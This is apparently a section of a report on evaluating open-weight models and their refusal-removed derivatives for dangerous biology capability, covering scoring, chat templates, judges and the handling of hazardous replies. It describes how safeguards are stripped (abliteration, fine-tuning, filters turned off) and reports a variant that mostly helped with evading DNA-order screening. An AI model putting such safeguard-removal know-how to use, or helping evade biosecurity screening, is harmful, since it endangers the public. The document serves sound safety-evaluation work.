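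Luck in the choice of requests also inflates the highest score. If 30 derivatives all had a true compliance rate of 80% and each answered its own random set of 50 requests, the highest score would be around 91%. Giving every derivative the same requests removes some of this noise. To deal with the rest, the evaluator can use half of the requests to find the most permissive derivative and report only its score on the other half.

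### Preparing a helpful-only version

Qualified evaluators can make their own altered versions instead of relying on what hobbyists have published. The same team can then alter every release in the same way, include releases that have no published derivatives, and, if the developer cooperates, finish before the weights become public. Wallace and colleagues altered only gpt-oss, but a fair comparison would require altering its rivals in the same way.

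Evaluators can study the effect of safeguards by testing variants that share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several such variants of a closed OpenAI model. Some had the public product's full safeguards, one had the separate biology filters switched off, and an unreleased variant had no biological safeguards. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

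One task measured whether the model, working as an agent, would help someone evade screening of DNA orders. The variants with full safeguards refused every request. With the filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in that setting. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters.

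Testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness, because the filters hid it. For an open-weight model, the setting without filters matters most, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them that way.

The variant without biological safeguards refused nothing and scored 69.8% on the same task, so SecureBio could measure ability where the public product would have shown only refusals. An evaluator of an open-weight release could likewise report results for both the original and the helpful-only version.

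The main weakness of this design is that the result depends on the evaluator's skill. A team that removes refusals poorly may leave more in place than a hobbyist would, and then report that the safeguards are durable. Comparing the team's version with a few published derivatives would expose the problem. If any of them refuses less and is just as capable, the team's version is not the worst case.

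Cost is the other obstacle, because the largest releases need more hardware than most outside testers have. Secure storage and staff who can judge dangerous answers add to the expense. Government institutes and developers can meet these demands more easily than universities can.

### Reporting knowledge alone

The design that takes the least work tests only the original release. The evaluator gives it multiple-choice questions, takes the most probable letter as its answer, and assumes that a derivative would comply with every request. Under that assumption, the effective dangerous capability of each open release equals its accuracy on the questions.

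Evaluators could assume that derivatives comply with every request, which is often a reasonable approximation for releases that rely on refusal training. Under this assumption, a model with an accuracy of 0.8 scores 0.8, compared with 0.72 if its derivatives actually comply with 90% of requests. The test can use harmless questions, and anyone with the weights can repeat it.

The assumption fails if some releases keep more of their refusals than others. If a developer found a way to make refusals last, so that altered copies complied with only 40% of requests, the true score would be 0.32, but the knowledge score would still be 0.8. Developers would get no credit for the improvement and have less reason to attempt it.

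Knowledge scores can also be too low for a derivative if its maker trained it on material that the developer had filtered out of the original model's training data, as the AI Security Institute's work on protein models showed.

A measured score is a better guide to what a model can do than a developer's description of its data filtering. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology-related datasets. To see the effect of the reduction, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without it, after training both to stop refusing. The two performed about equally well in biology. They may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reduction, but a reader who knew only that OpenAI had cut the data might have expected gpt-oss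 to be weaker.

### Checking the files and the template

A derivative can differ from its original in ways unrelated to refusals. During the July 2026 study of share-price predictions, Fafuła found two such differences and reports that each had produced a result that looked publishable.

The first came from compression. In a pilot, Fafuła compared an original with an abliterated copy that someone had compressed with a different program. The copy's low-confidence predictions had disappeared, which made it appear more confident than the original. Fafuła then repeated the test with the files at their full published precision, and the abliterated Gemma model was less confident than its original. About 30% of its predictions had a stated confidence of 0.60 or less, compared with 16% for the original.

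The pilot models were also much less consistent. When Fafuła asked for the same prediction five times, the answers conflicted in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% in the clean test. Fafuła attributes much of the inconsistency to the compression and a more complicated prompt. A tester who stopped after the pilot would have blamed abliteration for effects that came largely from the setup.

The second error came from a chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the exact text a model receives. The abliterated Gemma model had an older template than the original model. The older template wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and punctuation, so the two models received different text from the same prompt. Fafuła discarded the abliterated model's results and collected all 5,400 of its predictions again with the original model's template. The increase in optimism was larger in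 the new data, so the faulty template had hidden part of the effect.

A template error could distort a test of refusals even more. The Llama-2 70B that Arditi and colleagues edited rarely complied when Meta's default instructions were present, so a template that adds or drops such instructions without the evaluator noticing could make the same derivative look harmless or almost unrestricted.

Fafuła's checks would work for any comparison of this kind. Fafuła computed a hash of every file and compared each altered model's hashes with the original's. A hash is a short string that changes if any character of the file changes, so this showed which parts differed, including templates and settings as well as weights. Fafuła then compared the exact text that each pair of models received and checked its length against the logs. The two Qwen models' templates looked different but produced identical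 text in all 1,080 cases, so that difference was harmless.

Identical serving means running an original and its derivative with the same software, settings and numerical precision. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used one program for models in a common compressed format and another for the rest, and gave each model the template named in its own files. These differences could not plausibly explain the large gap between derivatives and originals, but they could affect the ranking of two derivatives whose scores are a few points apart.

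An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of removing refusals should hold everything else constant. But people who download a derivative usually run it with whatever template and compression its publisher chose, so the evaluator should also test it as published to learn how it behaves for them. If the two results differ, the comparison should include both.

### Requests, judges and separate scores

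Evaluators should test each derivative on the same requests as its original model, which serves as the control. These should include harmless requests, because a derivative that fails those is probably damaged, and its failures on dangerous requests are then weak evidence of how willing it is to help.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides 542 requests about biology that suit this purpose. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the requests and approved them by consensus over three rounds of review. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous information, and 149 concern research that vetted scientists may legitimately need. The remaining 144 requests are harmless, though some come close to what a model should refuse.

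The set's size makes scores more precise. With 398 requests, chance typically shifts a compliance rate near 80% by about 2 points, compared with about 6 points for 50 requests. Marshall and colleagues also varied the tone, length and directness of the requests so that a model can't succeed by reacting to alarming words. However, all the requests are in English, and none cover chemistry, so an evaluator interested in chemical weapons would need another set.

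Closed models need fixed test dates as much as derivatives do. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models, some of which changed within three months. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous requests after Google added API-level refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less than before. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A comparison that tested closed models in spring and derivatives in autumn would mix the effects of removing refusals with those of these updates.

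Evaluators need to check automated judges against human labels, because the judges' accuracy varies widely. The human-labeled sample should include replies from both originals and derivatives, since a judge that handles clear refusals well may misjudge an altered model's warnings and partial answers. Reflection AI used three models as a jury for its biology requests and took the majority verdict. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. Language models often make the same mistakes, though, so a jury reduces the need for human checks but doesn't eliminate it.

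Evaluators need to score compliance and correctness separately. Hadley (2026) makes this case in *Guardrails Under Test*, written on behalf of Tech Against Terrorism, which he directs. He argues that a model that agrees to help but answers badly has a different problem from one that refuses reliably, and that the two need different remedies.

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot also tried to measure what the models' answers added to public information. The testers had software run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person might find in a similar time, and graded the difference between those findings and the answers. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search findings.

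An "at least one" criterion has the same flaw as using the highest score in a sample, because more attempts make a model more likely to meet it. A model that exceeds the baseline in 1% of its answers has a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 90 questions. The share of answers that exceed the baseline is a better basis for comparing models, as long as every model receives the same questions.

### How a ranking can reverse

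This example uses three invented models to show how much the choice of version can matter. Each score measures effective dangerous capability, defined as accuracy multiplied by compliance. The example assumes that altering a model does not change its accuracy. The last column adds an attack that raises the closed model's compliance to an illustrative 60%.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance, original | Compliance, derivative | Score, originals only | Score, with derivatives | Score, with Z under attack |
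|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X | 0.8 | 5% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Open Y | 0.5 | 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Closed Z | 0.9 | 15% | No derivative | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.54 |

If evaluators test only the original models, X looks the safest and Y the most dangerous. Including derivatives gives X the highest score, because X knows more than Y and its training to refuse almost everything no longer matters in the altered copy.

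This reversal doesn't depend on exact figures. If the derivatives of both models comply with 90% of requests, X stays above Y unless altering X cuts its accuracy from 0.8 to below 0.5. Tests of abliterated models have found much smaller losses.

The comparison with Z is much less certain. Without an attack, Z scores far below both open models. With an accuracy of 0.9, it would overtake Y if an attack raised Z's compliance above 50%, and X if compliance rose above 80%. The ranking therefore depends on how much time, money and skill the evaluator allows the attacker, and the published table should state those limits.

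If a developer's own helpful-only version of Z complied with every request, Z would score 0.9 and come first, but that score belongs in the table only as an upper limit.

Many real open-weight models are more like Y than X. In SecureBio's results for 52 models, even the most cautious open-weight model, in its original form, refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology requests. Reflection AI's Beam, which came later, refused more than half. On these requests, including derivatives would raise many open models' scores less than X's, but it could still change their ranking if the models differ in knowledge.

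### Handling the hazards of the test

Testing whether models help with dangerous requests can produce dangerous answers. Evaluators can reduce this risk by measuring correctness only on benign questions. Dombrowski and colleagues did this, and they published their dangerous requests without answers.

SecureBio is more cautious and gives its requests only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who apply. This also keeps the requests out of public training data, where a developer or the maker of a derivative could train on them and spoil the test.

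The replies need even tighter control than the requests, because a capable derivative may produce accurate instructions. Evaluators can limit access to a few qualified people, record who reads what, and delete the replies after grading and checking them. Cutting every reply short would reduce the hazard further, but would also hide cases where a model first refuses and then helps.

Evaluators should run derivatives on machines with no internet connection. Isolation keeps altered weights and dangerous replies from leaking, and stops models that can use software tools from acting on outside systems. It also protects the evaluator, since the files come from strangers and some older model file formats are less secure than newer ones.

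Isolating the test machine makes grading harder, because the most accurate judge in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was a closed model, which a tester can use only by sending the models' replies to another company. An open-weight judge can run on the isolated machine, but the best one in that comparison was somewhat less accurate. The closed judge is probably the better choice for harmless or mildly harmful requests, but a local judge with more human checking would be safer for detailed answers about biological or chemical weapons.

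Evaluators should publish results by original model family and never publish a ranking of named derivatives. For example, an evaluator could report that three derivatives of a release had an average compliance rate of 88% and a highest rate of 93%, along with the sample date and the original model's score. Readers could then compare releases without learning which copy to download. If a release has only one derivative, reporting its result this way could still identify it, so the evaluator could combine the result with those for derivatives of other releases in the same family.

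Evaluators differ on whether to name the derivatives they test. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* lists every derivative it tested with its compliance rate, along with all the requests and replies. This lets other researchers repeat the work, but it also helps anyone looking for a compliant model to find one. Hadley describes the two derivatives in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot without naming them.

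Developers could publish family-level results in their model cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that covers whether testing has confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass a model's safeguards, and how the model responds to direct requests, paraphrases, role-play and conversations that escalate over several turns. A compliance rate for altered copies would fit alongside those items.

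### What secrecy costs

Restricting access to the requests, replies and names of derivatives makes a result harder to check. Outsiders could not tell whether an evaluator had tested the same derivative twice, used a broken template or relied on a poor judge. Fafuła caught the template error only by examining the exact text the models received, which readers of a confidential test could not see.

Releasing only some of a study's materials still helps outsiders check it. Fafuła released all the predictions, the prompt and the analysis code, but not the analysts' notes that the models had read, which belong to a private system. Anyone can therefore recalculate the results, but only someone with access to that system can generate the predictions again. A test of dangerous requests could release each reply's label without its text. Outsiders could then recalculate the averages and margins of error,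 though they would still have to trust the labels.

Publishing the plan in advance would also limit an evaluator's freedom to choose a striking result. The plan could fix the sampling dates, the number of derivatives, the judge and the scoring rule without revealing anything hazardous. Fafuła registered in advance a plan to count predictions with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but almost none were that low, so Fafuła then used a cutoff of 0.60 and labeled that result exploratory. Readers could see that the cutoff had changed after the data came in and give the result less weight.

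Evaluators can withhold the names of the derivatives they tested and still prove later which ones they were. To do this, they combine the whole list with a long random number and publish a hash of the result. Nobody can work out the list from that hash, but an auditor who later receives the list and the number can confirm that the evaluator has not changed the list. Publishing an ordinary hash of each file would not keep the names secret, because anyone with a copy of the file could compute the same hash and recognize it.

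The strongest check would be for a second qualified team to repeat the test with the same stored files and restricted requests. That would cost more and give more people access to hazardous material. Repeating a random part of each comparison would be cheaper and would still catch many errors in templates, serving and grading. It would not catch a poor choice of requests, since both teams would use the same ones.
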